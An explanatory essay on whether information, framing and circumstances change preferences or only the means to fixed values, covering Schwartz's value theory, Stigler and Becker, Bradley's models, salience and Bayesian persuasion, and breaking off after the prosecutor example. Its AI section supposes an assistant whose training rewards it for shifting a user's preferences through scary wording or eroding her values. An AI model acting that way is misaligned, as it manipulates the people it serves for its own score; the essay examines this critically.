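# Preferences and values: can information, framing and circumstances change what a person wants?

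## Preferences, basic values and the claim that values stay fixed

Economists, psychologists and philosophers study how and why people's preferences change. Some changes are easy to explain, such as when a shopper reads that a product is unsafe and buys another. Other changes look deeper, as when someone who once cared mostly about adventure comes to care mostly about a quiet life. Researchers disagree about how many changes are of the deeper sort, and some hold that none are. The dispute matters in practice because advertisers, governments, newspapers and now conversational AI systems all affect what people hear about their options, and in what words. If people's deepest aims stay fixed, this influence can change only the means they choose to pursue them.

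A preference is one person's ranking of two or more concrete options. She may prefer A to B, prefer B to A, or be indifferent between them. Theorists usually assume that such rankings are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and complete (she has some ranking for every pair), though real people often violate both assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats preferences as states of mind and choices as actions, and a person's choice may not match her preference. For example, a dinner guest who would like an apple may leave the last one in the bowl out of politeness, so anyone who inferred her taste in fruit from that choice would get it wrong.

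Many preferences rest on other preferences. In *Preference Change*, a book on decision theory, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) imagine a choice between two lottery tickets. The chooser has no reason to prefer either until she learns that one has won. Her new preference for that ticket is derived, because it depends on a belief (this ticket won) and another preference (for the money). A fundamental preference rests on no other preference. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that everybody must have some fundamental preferences. Otherwise, each chain of preferences would either be infinite, which no finite brain could store, or loop back on itself, so that a person justified her career by her love of thinking and her love of thinking by her career. Which preferences are fundamental differs between people. For example, one believer may have a fundamental preference for obeying God and want to do good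 because God commands it, while another obeys God because she has a fundamental preference for doing good.

A basic value is a broad, lasting aim, such as security or benevolence, that guides choices in many situations. Fundamental preferences are easily confused with basic values, but they can be trivial. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a woman who simply likes the smell of old books better than that of Chanel No. 5. If she tires of the smell of old books, one of her fundamental preferences has changed, but her basic values may not have.

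### A commuter who stops driving

Take a commuter, Ruth, who prefers driving to work to taking the train. The train is cheaper, but she values safety and independence and believes that the car gives her more of both. Decision theorists would describe her with expected utility: score each outcome by how much she wants it, weight each score by its probability, and add up. With invented numbers, suppose that leaving home whenever she likes is worth 10 points to her, that the extra cost of the car takes away 12, and that a serious accident would take away 100,000. She believes that serious accidents happen on 1 car journey in 100,000 and on 6 train journeys in 100,000. The car's lead over the train is then

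$$10 - 12 + 100{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{6}{100{,}000} - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right) = 10 - 12 + 5 = 3$$

and she drives.

Now suppose she reads the accident statistics and finds that she had the two risks the wrong way round. The safety term changes from 5 to −5, the car trails by 7, and she takes the train. She still wants the same things from a journey. Her derived preference changed only because her belief about the risks did.

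Suppose instead that Ruth learns nothing new. She has read that 99,999 car journeys in 100,000 end without a serious accident, and then she reads on a poster that 1 in 100,000 ends with one. Both sentences report the same fact, so her calculation is unchanged and she ought to keep driving. Yet people do change their minds when the same facts are described in different words or with a different emphasis, an effect called framing. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) offer one explanation. They propose that a preference depends on which properties of the options are salient, meaning which ones figure in the person's thinking at the moment of choice. One car buyer thinks about price, safety and the environment, and another about whether the car will impress the neighbours. The poster may have made accidents more salient to Ruth without changing how much she would give,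 on reflection, to avoid one.

Or the timetable might change, so that trains that ran every hour now run every five minutes until midnight. The train then gives her most of the independence that she used to get only from the car. The independence term falls from 10 to 2, and the car trails by 5. The train service has improved, while her values and her beliefs about the risks have stayed the same.

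Finally, she may come to care less about safety. If an accident now counts for 20,000 points instead of 100,000, the safety term shrinks from 5 to 1. That no longer makes up for the cost of the car, so she switches by a margin of 1. Her values have changed only in this last of the four stories, but a neighbour who sees her walk to the station can't tell which story is true.

Information can also change what a person wants without correcting her beliefs about it. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who gets a letter about the death of a loved one and loses her taste for company. The letter gives her no reason to think parties are worse than she had supposed. So a preference change that begins with information is not necessarily a derived one.

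### Schwartz's theory of basic values

To test whether values change, researchers need a list of values and a way to measure them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published such a list in 1992, and it has since prompted hundreds of studies. He defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or a group. He wanted a set that people in every society would recognise, so he derived ten values from three problems every society has to solve, which are meeting individuals' needs as living organisms, coordinating social life, and ensuring the survival and welfare of groups. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same range of values into nineteen in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012).

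| Value (1992) | What it aims at | Divisions in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
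| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Dividing values more finely can matter. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security tended to see immigration as harmful, while concern for personal security did not predict this view.

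The values form a circle. One action can serve neighbouring values together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for instance, suits both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The circle has two broad oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) against self-transcendence (putting others' interests first). Schwartz thinks of the circle as continuous, like a colour wheel, so it can correctly be divided into either ten values or nineteen. Ruth's independence belongs to self-direction, on the openness side, and her safety to personal security, on the conservation side. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between those two sides. As long as Ruth believes that the car is safer, she can drive without noticing the conflict, but once she learns the accident statistics,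 she has to decide whether independence or safety matters more to her.

Researchers measure that ordering. Most people think well of most of the values on the list, so they differ mainly in their value priorities, the relative importance they give to each. An older questionnaire of Schwartz's asks people to rate values directly, from "opposed to my values" to "supreme importance". The 2012 questionnaire measures them less directly, with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, of a person with certain goals or wishes. Respondents mark how much that person is like them. Researchers infer respondents' values from these ratings, and usually compare each score with the respondent's own average, because some people agree with nearly everything.

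Schwartz and colleagues tested this version on 6,059 people in ten countries. The nineteen values were statistically distinguishable and fell largely in the predicted order around the circle. Nearly two thirds of the respondents were students, and the samples were recruited for convenience. This matters little for testing how values relate to one another, but it makes the samples a poor basis for saying what any nation values. A more important limit for studying change is that a score records how someone answered on one day. If Ruth's score for personal security is lower in June than it was in May, she may care less about safety, or she may have interpreted three sentences in the questionnaire a little differently.

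### Two forms of the fixed-values thesis

The fixed-values thesis is the claim that people's basic values stay the same and only the options they choose to serve them change. On the strong form of the thesis, values never change. Dietrich and List (2011) find a version of it in the standard models of rational choice, which have no room for "genuine preference change". In these models, a rational agent's preferences over fully described states of the world stay fixed, and only her preferences over other things, such as policies, can shift. The fixed preferences are called fundamental preferences, where a psychologist would speak of values, but the structure is the same. On this view, every change of mind must be like Ruth's response to the accident statistics or the new timetable.

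A person whose priorities changed permanently while her beliefs and options stayed the same would refute the strong form of the claim. But a defender can always suppose that some belief changed unnoticed, or that a more abstract aim lay behind the value that changed, as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did in 1977 for addiction and fashion. Ruth's waning interest in safety could be redescribed as a constant interest in "peace of mind", which she now gets in some other way. The claim can be tested only if its defender names the values beforehand, as Schwartz does, and then accepts the measured results.

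The weak form of the claim holds that values change, but far more slowly than preferences. Testing it means measuring both in the same people over the same period and allowing for random variation in questionnaire answers, so the most direct evidence comes from studies that question people repeatedly over years. Slow drift in values over decades would contradict the strong form but not the weak one. Evidence against the weak form would be a brief event, such as a film or a single conversation, that moved people's value priorities about as far as it moved their choices among options, with the shift still present months later. If the shift faded by the next day, the likelier explanation would be that the event had made some values temporarily more salient. The weak form could also fail if preferences turned out to change as slowly as values, or more slowly. Someone can drive to work for thirty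 years out of habit while the concerns that first led her to drive fade away.

### Why the distinction matters for AI

Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, but its researchers mostly work with preferences. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about this kind of training, so the sample probably leans towards it, though its papers are among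 the most cited in the field.

There is a good case for preference-based alignment, the practice of training or designing AI systems to satisfy the preferences that people express or reveal. Nobody knows how to write "benevolence" into a training objective, but a person can say in seconds which of two answers she likes better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any ranking of uncertain prospects that obeys a few axioms of rationality can be represented by a utility function, which a machine can maximise. Economists have long used preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare because, as Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, they hold that people's lives go better as they get more of what they prefer. The method has also worked, up to a point. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), who criticise it in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, grant that it has led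 models to give answers that users prefer and has reduced harmful output.

Li also lists standard objections to the proxy. People prefer things because of false information, they adjust their wants to narrow circumstances (philosophers call the result an adaptive preference), and some of their preferences are passing whims. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and reject preferences as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out what explains them. A single utility number assumes that all values can be measured on a common scale, but some resist this. Expected utility theory offers no guidance on which preferences are acceptable. A system that simply matches a person's preferences also assumes that they are complete, the same in every context, unaffected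 by other people, and unchanging. When they change, it is unclear which version the system should match.

Ruth's commute shows how much a record of choices leaves out. Alignment researchers commonly assume that people choose noisily, and take better options more often than worse ones:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of choice $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is its expected utility, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$ and a lead of 3 points for driving, Ruth drives on about 95 per cent of days. A system with a log of her journeys could infer the 3 from the 95 per cent. It could not break the 3 down into the 10, −12 and 5 that make it up, and when she moved to the train, the log would fit any of the four stories. Direct feedback has a similar defect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe that the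 training treats all of it alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a surface taste. They also analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from AI. Truthfulness, at 49 per cent, was the only value that more than a quarter asked for. Some of those people meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others a willingness to give unpopular views.

The problem is larger when the system can talk to Ruth. Suppose its training rewards it whenever she gets the option she prefers, but it can offer only train tickets. It cannot give her the car, but its score will rise if she comes to prefer the train, and by the same amount whether the cause is accurate statistics, frightening wording or a gradual weakening of her wish for independence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raised the score. How bad that would be depends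 a good deal on whether the fixed-values thesis is true. If Ruth's values stay fixed, she can still judge the outcome by them and, with better information, conclude that the system misled her. If her values changed along with her preferences, she may look back and approve of everything that happened.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet the standards of their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. A good travel assistant does not talk customers out of wanting a car to fill train seats, so the proposal removes the reward for trying to change what Ruth wants. A harder problem remains, because the people who negotiate the standards also have preferences and values, and they too will be getting information and advice from AI systems.

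## Can fixed values explain every change of preference?

The best-known defence of fixed values is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by the University of Chicago economists Stigler and Becker. The title is a Latin maxim, "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually quote to end an argument that reasoning can't settle, such as when one person likes opera and another doesn't. Stigler and Becker gave a different reason for not arguing about tastes: they are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They were claiming that tastes are stable over time and that they hardly differ between people. The fixed-values thesis needs only the first claim, so evidence that people differ in what they fundamentally want would count against Stigler and Becker but not against the thesis.

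Stigler and Becker wanted to avoid lazy explanations. If an economist explains a rise in wine sales by saying that people came to like wine more, it is hard to see what could prove her wrong, and she has no reason to look further. Stigler and Becker proposed to trace every change in behaviour to a change in prices or incomes, with "price" understood very broadly. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (1985) later described the underlying problem in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*. He wrote that tastes are intractable, yet economists cannot do without them, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, still calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics.

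### Wanting what goods are for

Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or to build a shelter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that people care about what they can do with goods, and Stigler and Becker built their theory on the same idea. In their theory, what households ultimately want is "commodities", such as music appreciation or social distinction, which they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill:

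$$U = U(Z_1, \dots, Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S, Y_i)$$

Each $Z$ is a commodity, $X$ stands for the goods that go into it, $t$ for time, $S$ for skill and $Y$ for anything else that affects production. The utility function $U$ never changes. Shops don't sell these commodities, but each commodity has a shadow price, which is what the household gives up to produce one more unit. For Ruth, the commuter, the car and the train are goods, and the commodities she wants from them are safety and independence.

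Music shows how the theory works. The more good music a man hears, the economist Alfred Marshall had written, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that his skill grows and his taste stays the same. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth £12, and that as a novice she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening. A unit costs her £12. After some years of concerts she hears more in the same music and gets three units an hour, so a unit now costs £4, and she consumes more of it, as people do when something gets cheaper. Their full formula for the effective price is

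$$\pi_M = \frac{w}{MP} - A$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour, $MP$ is the appreciation that an extra hour yields, and $A$ is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later by building her skill. $A$ shrinks towards zero late in life, when she has few years left in which to use the skill. Stigler and Becker therefore expect a growing attachment to music to be stronger in the young than in the old.

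The theory also implies that the listener can come to appreciate music more while spending less time on it. As a novice, she listened for two hours a week and got two units of appreciation. Now that each unit takes her only 20 minutes, she will listen for three hours if she wants nine units, but for only an hour and a half if she wants four and a half. Whether her hours rise depends on how much more appreciation she wants when each unit takes less time.

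With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the user's capacity to produce the commodity he wants, euphoria, so its effective price rises. Say a dose once gave ten units of euphoria and now gives five. If his demand for euphoria responds little to price, he may settle for eight units, which take 1.6 doses. He takes more heroin and enjoys less euphoria, with the same tastes as before. Stigler and Becker concluded that taxing harmfully addictive goods or imprisoning dealers will mostly take money from addicts and do little to reduce their use.

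They gave a similar account of custom. When a country's economy changes permanently, the young usually change their ways more than the old. An old person has a lifetime of skills suited to the old conditions and few years left to profit from new skills, so she would have reason to change less than her granddaughter even if they wanted exactly the same things. Many people instead put the difference down to the old being set in their tastes.

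### Advertising as a price cut

John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist whom Stigler and Becker chose as their opponent on advertising, held that its central function is to create wants that did not exist before. They answered with a simple equation for what a household gets from one firm's product:

$$Z = g(A, E, y)\cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the number of units of the product, $A$ is the firm's advertising, $E$ is the household's education and other human capital, and $y$ covers other influences, such as rival firms' advertising. The multiplier $g$ is the amount of the commodity the household gets from each unit. More advertising raises $g$, though by less and less. If each unit costs $p$, the effective price of the commodity is $p/g$.

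Suppose Ruth drinks herbal tea to relax in the evenings. One brand costs £4 a box and another costs £3, and she thinks a box of either gives her one unit of relaxation, so she buys the £3 brand. Then the makers of the £4 brand advertise a soothing root in their recipe, and she comes to believe that a box of it gives her two units. For that brand, $g$ has risen from 1 to 2, and the effective price of a unit of relaxation has halved from £4 to £2. This is less than the rival's £3, so she switches. Her ranking of the two teas has reversed, although she values a unit of relaxation as much as she did before. The advertisement has had the same effect on her choice as a price cut to £2, but the company still charges £4.

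The company could even charge more. If rival brands hold the going price of relaxation at £3 a unit, a box that buyers believe to contain two units can sell for up to £6. Stigler and Becker therefore predicted that a firm may gain more from advertising when its customers can get the same commodity from many other sellers, because the extra relaxation that buyers think they are getting then does not push down the price of a unit. They noted that this prediction assumes competition leaves a firm just as able to make its product seem different.

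The equation works equally well if the belief is false. Stigler and Becker wrote that the advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from each unit. If the root does nothing, Ruth pays £4 for what the other brand would give her for £3, so she loses £1 on every box, judged by her own unchanged taste for relaxation. Fixed tastes therefore do not protect people from being misled, but they do give Ruth a standard by which to complain if she finds out.

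Ruth may well find out whether what she was told about tea is true, because she can notice whether she feels more relaxed. But she will hardly ever learn from her own commute that what somebody told her about the train's accident risk was wrong. Even at 6 serious accidents in 100,000 journeys, someone who makes 500 journeys a year would expect about one in 33 years. People can also deceive without lying. Stigler and Becker doubted that one can tell informative from persuasive advertising by its content, since a plain and true offer to sell dollar bills for ten cents would persuade almost anyone. Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics, studies how far a person can steer others by choosing which truths to tell them.

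### Beliefs and desires in Bradley's models

A household production function lumps together beliefs, skills and circumstances. Separating what a person learns, how confident she was beforehand and what she ultimately wants helps show how much fixed tastes can explain. The philosopher Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) does this by comparing three models, each of which allows more of these to change than the one before.

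In the classical conditioning model, only a person's information changes. When she learns for certain that $A$ is true, her new confidence in any claim $X$ becomes her earlier confidence in $X$ on the supposition that $A$ is true, written $P(X \mid A)$. Her preferences among actions then follow by expected utility. This covers Ruth's change of mind when she reads the accident statistics, and it covers the tea advertisement if she takes it as fact. Dietrich and List point out that the model has trouble with other cases. A person can learn in this way only what she already thought possible, but people sometimes encounter things that had never occurred to them. And because whatever she learns stays certain, the model can hardly describe someone who switches back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change.

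The Jeffrey conditioning model, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also lets her prior beliefs change. An experience may shift her confidence without making her certain of anything. Suppose a colleague whom Ruth half trusts tells her that she has the two risks the wrong way round. If $q$ is her confidence that the car is the safer option, the car's lead over the train is

$$10 - 12 + 5q - 5(1 - q) = 10q - 7$$

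With $q$ close to 1, the lead is almost 3 and she drives. If the remark lowers her confidence to 0.6, the lead is −1 and she takes the train, though she can't name anything new she has learned. A rumour, a tone of voice or a half-remembered headline could have the same effect. Her confidence can recover later, so the model allows her to switch back. It cannot describe a change of preference in someone whose beliefs all stay the same.

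The generalised conditioning model lets her fundamental desires change too. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the formula for the case in which desires change and beliefs do not:

$$v^*(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \left[v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] p(A_i \mid X)$$

Here $v(X)$ is how much a person wanted $X$ before, and $v^*(X)$ is how much she wants it now. The $A_i$ are the outcomes towards which her attitude has changed, and each change is weighted by the probability of that outcome given $X$. In the version of Ruth's story where she comes to care less about safety, the value she gives an accident rises by 80,000, from −100,000 to −20,000. By her original beliefs, the chance of an accident is 6 in 100,000 on the train and 1 in 100,000 in the car, so the train gains 4.8 points and the car gains 0.8. The car's lead falls by 4 points, from 3 to −1, and she changes to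 the train without having learned anything new about trains or cars.

The formula applies only if she ranks everything else as she did before, both on the supposition that an accident happens and on the supposition that none does. Bradley showed, as Grüne-Yanoff reports, that for any preferences before and after a change, some way of dividing up the outcomes makes the formula fit. The model can therefore represent every possible change of preference, so the fact that it fits one is no evidence that a desire changed. The model only describes changes, and whoever uses it has to say independently which desire changed and why.

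Grüne-Yanoff illustrates a further difficulty with a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After sampling the Afghan and Chinese menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she kept her other rankings, her preferences would be circular. Three orders would fit her new preference: Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan; or Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. Bradley's formula does not determine which she should adopt. Grüne-Yanoff recommends a principle of conservatism, that people should give up no more of their preferences than consistency requires, partly because revising them takes effort and partly because long-term plans depend on stable preferences. If one counts reversed pairs, the principle rules out the last order, which reverses all three of her old rankings, but leaves the other two tied, since each reverses two. Anyone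 who persuades a consistent diner that Chinese food beats Afghan therefore also changes at least one of her rankings of the Bangladeshi restaurant, perhaps without mentioning it.

In the earlier paper *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley treats preference change as a judgement, a matter of making up one's mind, whereas Stigler and Becker's fixed-taste view treats it as the mechanical result of intrinsic desires plus information. On Bradley's view, Ruth might decide, after thinking it over, that she had been giving safety too much weight.

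### One ranking behind opposite choices

Dietrich and List hold fixed a person's ranking of combinations of properties, which they call her weighing relation, rather than her taste for commodities or her ranking of outcomes. Which properties are salient can vary. She prefers option $x$ to option $y$ if she ranks the salient properties of $x$ above those of $y$.

Their example uses four cakes, which may or may not be sweet and may or may not be healthy. Suppose someone ranks the combinations like this, and always will:

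$$\{\text{sweet, healthy}\} > \{\text{healthy}\} > \{\text{sweet}\} > \{\text{neither}\}$$

Her ranking of the cakes still depends on what she has in mind:

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie, above the two plain ones |
| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie, above the two unhealthy ones |
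| Neither | All four tie |

Suppose she ranks healthy above sweet and is choosing between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a plain, healthy one. She takes the healthy cake if she is thinking about both properties, but the sweet one if she is thinking only about sweetness. Her choice reverses even though she has learnt nothing new and her weighing relation is the same.

The table also shows that a baker can't sell her the sweet cake by reminding her how sweet it is while she is also thinking about her health. The baker needs her to stop thinking about health, and Dietrich and List allow for this, since attention to one kind of property can crowd out attention to another. They cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid ones in the United States, which suggested that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good a donation does. Framing experiments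 test this kind of shift in real choices.

Salience also explains a kind of conflict that fixed preferences don't easily explain. A man who is trying to give up alcohol may refuse to enter a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to become salient inside and overturn his present preference against drinking. He doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there. If his preferences over complete courses of events were fixed, as the standard theory assumes, he could go in, order water and leave.

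On Dietrich and List's main reading, the man's fundamental preferences change as he crosses the threshold, and only his weighing relation is constant. They also offer a second reading that would suit a defender of fixed preferences, on which the man has fixed preferences over options as he perceives them, and the bar changes his perception. They compare someone who thinks that a café latte and an Australian flat white are the same drink. He is indifferent between them until he notices a difference, and then a preference he already had between the drinks as he now perceives them can come into play. Dietrich and List think that psychology may have to decide between the two readings. Neither reading explains how a person comes by her weighing relation, or whether it ever changes, so the example shows that a fixed ranking can produce opposite choices but leaves open whether real people have a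 fixed ranking.

### Can anything refute the thesis?

Critics have long suspected that Stigler and Becker's argument is true only by definition. In a Mises Daily essay that borrows their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the writer Gene Callahan argues that they "define changes in taste out of existence" by relabelling them as changes in an unobservable stock of skill. He also questions their claim that everyone has the same tastes. If heroin users and music lovers want the same things, he asks, why do heroin users accept a shrinking return when music would give them a growing one, and if heroin is still the better choice, why don't music lovers take it?

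Stigler and Becker could reply that the two groups started with different skills and opportunities. But they had no account of how such differences arise, and said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

Stigler and Becker called their thesis that tastes are stable an assertion about the world that nobody could prove directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. They argued that an economist who assumes stable tastes keeps looking for hidden prices, which leads to predictions like the ones about drug taxes and older people's habits, whereas assuming a change of taste had never helped explain any significant behaviour. They also claimed that their distinction between harmful and beneficial addictions was testable. Economists can estimate how strongly demand responds to price without first deciding which kind an addiction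 is. A weak response then suggests a harmful addiction, and a strong one a beneficial addiction.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this defence, arguing that saying listening changes music's power to produce relaxation is not radically different from saying that it changes the taste for music (quoted in Jacobs 2016, *Accounting for Changing Tastes*). Suppose a listener's utility from $t$ hours of music is $S \times t$, where $S$ grows with experience. Stigler and Becker would interpret $S$ as skill, so that an hour of music now gives her more appreciation, which she values as she always did. Someone else could interpret $S$ as how much she likes an hour of music. Both interpretations use the same formula, so they predict the same choices.

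This holds well beyond the toy case. Jacobs reports that Frans Spinnewyn proved in 1981 that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model in which people's past consumption changes how much they enjoy consuming now, provided that they foresee the effect. This removes much of the advantage Stigler and Becker claimed, because a theory in which tastes are habits makes the same predictions about addiction. Data can show whether people look ahead (British consumption figures have suggested that they do, American ones that they don't), but this doesn't settle whether their tastes are fixed.

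The economist Joel Sobel complained in 2005 that a modeller who uses this approach can choose the level of skill, the form of the production function and even the commodities themselves. Jacobs concludes that this freedom makes the approach practically irrefutable and no better than saying that preferences change arbitrarily. He grants that the opposite approach is also arbitrary and that, strictly speaking, the stability of preferences is a matter of definition.

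Dissatisfied addicts are harder to explain with fixed values. Some check themselves into clinics, which critics including Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof took as a sign of a lasting conflict between what people want now and what they want in the long run. Becker replied in 1992 that an addict can regret a gamble that was reasonable when he took it, since he did not know how strongly each further dose would addict him. This explains regret, but it is less convincing for someone who pays today to be kept away from a drug he expects to want tomorrow. Dietrich and List's example of the man outside the bar fits that person better.

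Dietrich and List's own theory is open to a similar complaint, since anybody could explain any choice after the fact by supposing that the right property had been salient. They accept that a researcher must also specify which sets of properties can be salient together, which observable situations make which properties salient, and how the person weighs them. With all three, the theory predicts a choice in every situation. Even one can be enough to make the theory testable. If at most three properties can be salient at a time, a person can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference, because three yes-or-no properties have only eight combinations. Somebody who consistently ranked nine cakes in strict order at one sitting would refute that version of the theory.

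They also prove that, under a mild condition on which properties can be salient together, a single weighing relation explains all of a person's rankings exactly when two rules hold. The person must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties, and their ranking of two options must not change when a further property that neither option has becomes salient. So if a sign about nuts only made nuts salient, but reversed someone's choice between two nut-free cakes, no fixed weighing relation could explain the reversal.

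A determined defender of fixed values could say that the sign had also made her think of something else. Dietrich and List concede this, and observe that scientists in every field face the same choice between giving up a theory and giving up an assumption used to test it. That is fair, as long as researchers measure what people attend to instead of inferring it from the choice being explained.

### The case for real change

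If "she prefers A" only means "she chooses A", then a theory of fixed values and a theory of changing values that predict the same choices differ only in vocabulary. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this definition. They hold that preferences are mental states, realised in the brain, that cause people's choices. Otherwise, saying that someone put on a Bowie record because she prefers Bowie would explain nothing. On this view, if she starts playing more Bowie, there is a fact about whether she has become a better listener or has come to want something new, even if her choices would be the same either way.

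Economists who study errors of choice often assume that each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, hidden behind a layer of psychology that distorts them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that this picture is psychologically and philosophically problematic. Taking preferences to be real mental states does not imply that they are fixed. It gives a reason to study how they behave, and they may turn out to be unstable.

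Strohmaier and Messerli's main argument that fundamental preferences can change is causal. Heroin thoroughly disrupts the nervous system, on which preferences depend, so they say it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference unchanged. They make the same point about brain damage, sleep deprivation, and ordinary events such as growing up or pregnancy. Anyone who thinks that fundamental preferences survive all of these unchanged needs to explain why the usual causal effects do not occur, and Stigler and Becker never did.

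The heroin example is weaker than it looks, because heroin's action on the brain doesn't show whether it changes what the user wants or only what each dose does for him. If repeated use only blunted the pleasure of each dose, Stigler and Becker could call that a loss of the capacity to produce euphoria, which is what their model assumes. Evidence against them would have to show that a user's craving had grown without any change in what the drug gives him or in what he believes about it. Growing up is a better case. A boy who had no interest in romance at nine and thinks of little else at fifteen has learnt some things in between, but it is hard to believe that the difference is all information, or that he had the same wish for romance at nine and lacked the skill to satisfy it.

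A theory that lets preferences change includes fixed preferences as a special case, so Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that Stigler and Becker can't be right to claim that theirs is more general. Stigler and Becker can claim that their theory is simpler, but to keep tastes fixed they have to add euphoria, social distinction, stocks of skill and assumptions about demand. These additions may be, in Bradley's phrase, "as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" that they replace. Dietrich and List add that if every switch between cakes reflected new information, the cake buyer would need beliefs about a vast number of finely distinguished situations, more than anyone plausibly holds.

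These arguments make it likely that some fundamental preferences change, which is enough to refute Stigler and Becker. They do not show that basic values change, since a person can develop a craving for heroin while valuing security or benevolence exactly as before. Strohmaier and Messerli admit that existing models of preference change may describe these bodily cases poorly. They also advise even people who accept real change to try fixed-taste explanations first, because it is too easy to explain a puzzle by inventing a change of preference.

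Their advice can be applied to Ruth. Suppose she now takes the train and nobody knows why. If somebody misled her about the risks, she should go back to driving once she learns and believes the correct figures. If a poster about the cost of driving made her stop thinking about safety, a reminder about safety might bring her back to the car. If she switched because of the better timetable, she should return to driving when the railway cuts the service. If she keeps taking the train after all three changes, the most likely remaining explanation is that she wants something different from her journey.

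## How selective information and narratives steer a choice

The advertisement that sold Ruth the more expensive tea may have been false, but a persuader can also influence choices without lying. He can choose which facts a person sees, or leave the facts alone and tell her what they mean. Economists have a theory of each method. Both theories assume that the person's values are fixed, so they can't settle whether values change. They do show how far an outsider could shift someone's derived preferences even if the fixed-values thesis were true.

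### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a judge who must convict or acquit. A just verdict is worth 1 to her and an unjust one 0, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the full outcome.

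If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that always comes out "guilty" for guilty defendants and also comes out "guilty" for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Then

$$P(\text{"guilty"}) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{"guilty"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

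After a "guilty" report, the judge thinks the defendant is exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants, though he could make sure of it by having the investigation report slightly fewer innocent people as guilty. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

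| Out of 100 defendants | No investigation | The prosecutor's investigation | Perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everybody. Of every 100 defendants, she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. Only the prosecutor gains from the investigation, though nobody lied and the judge's preferences have not changed. Ignoring his reports would not help her, since she would still be right 70 per cent of the time.

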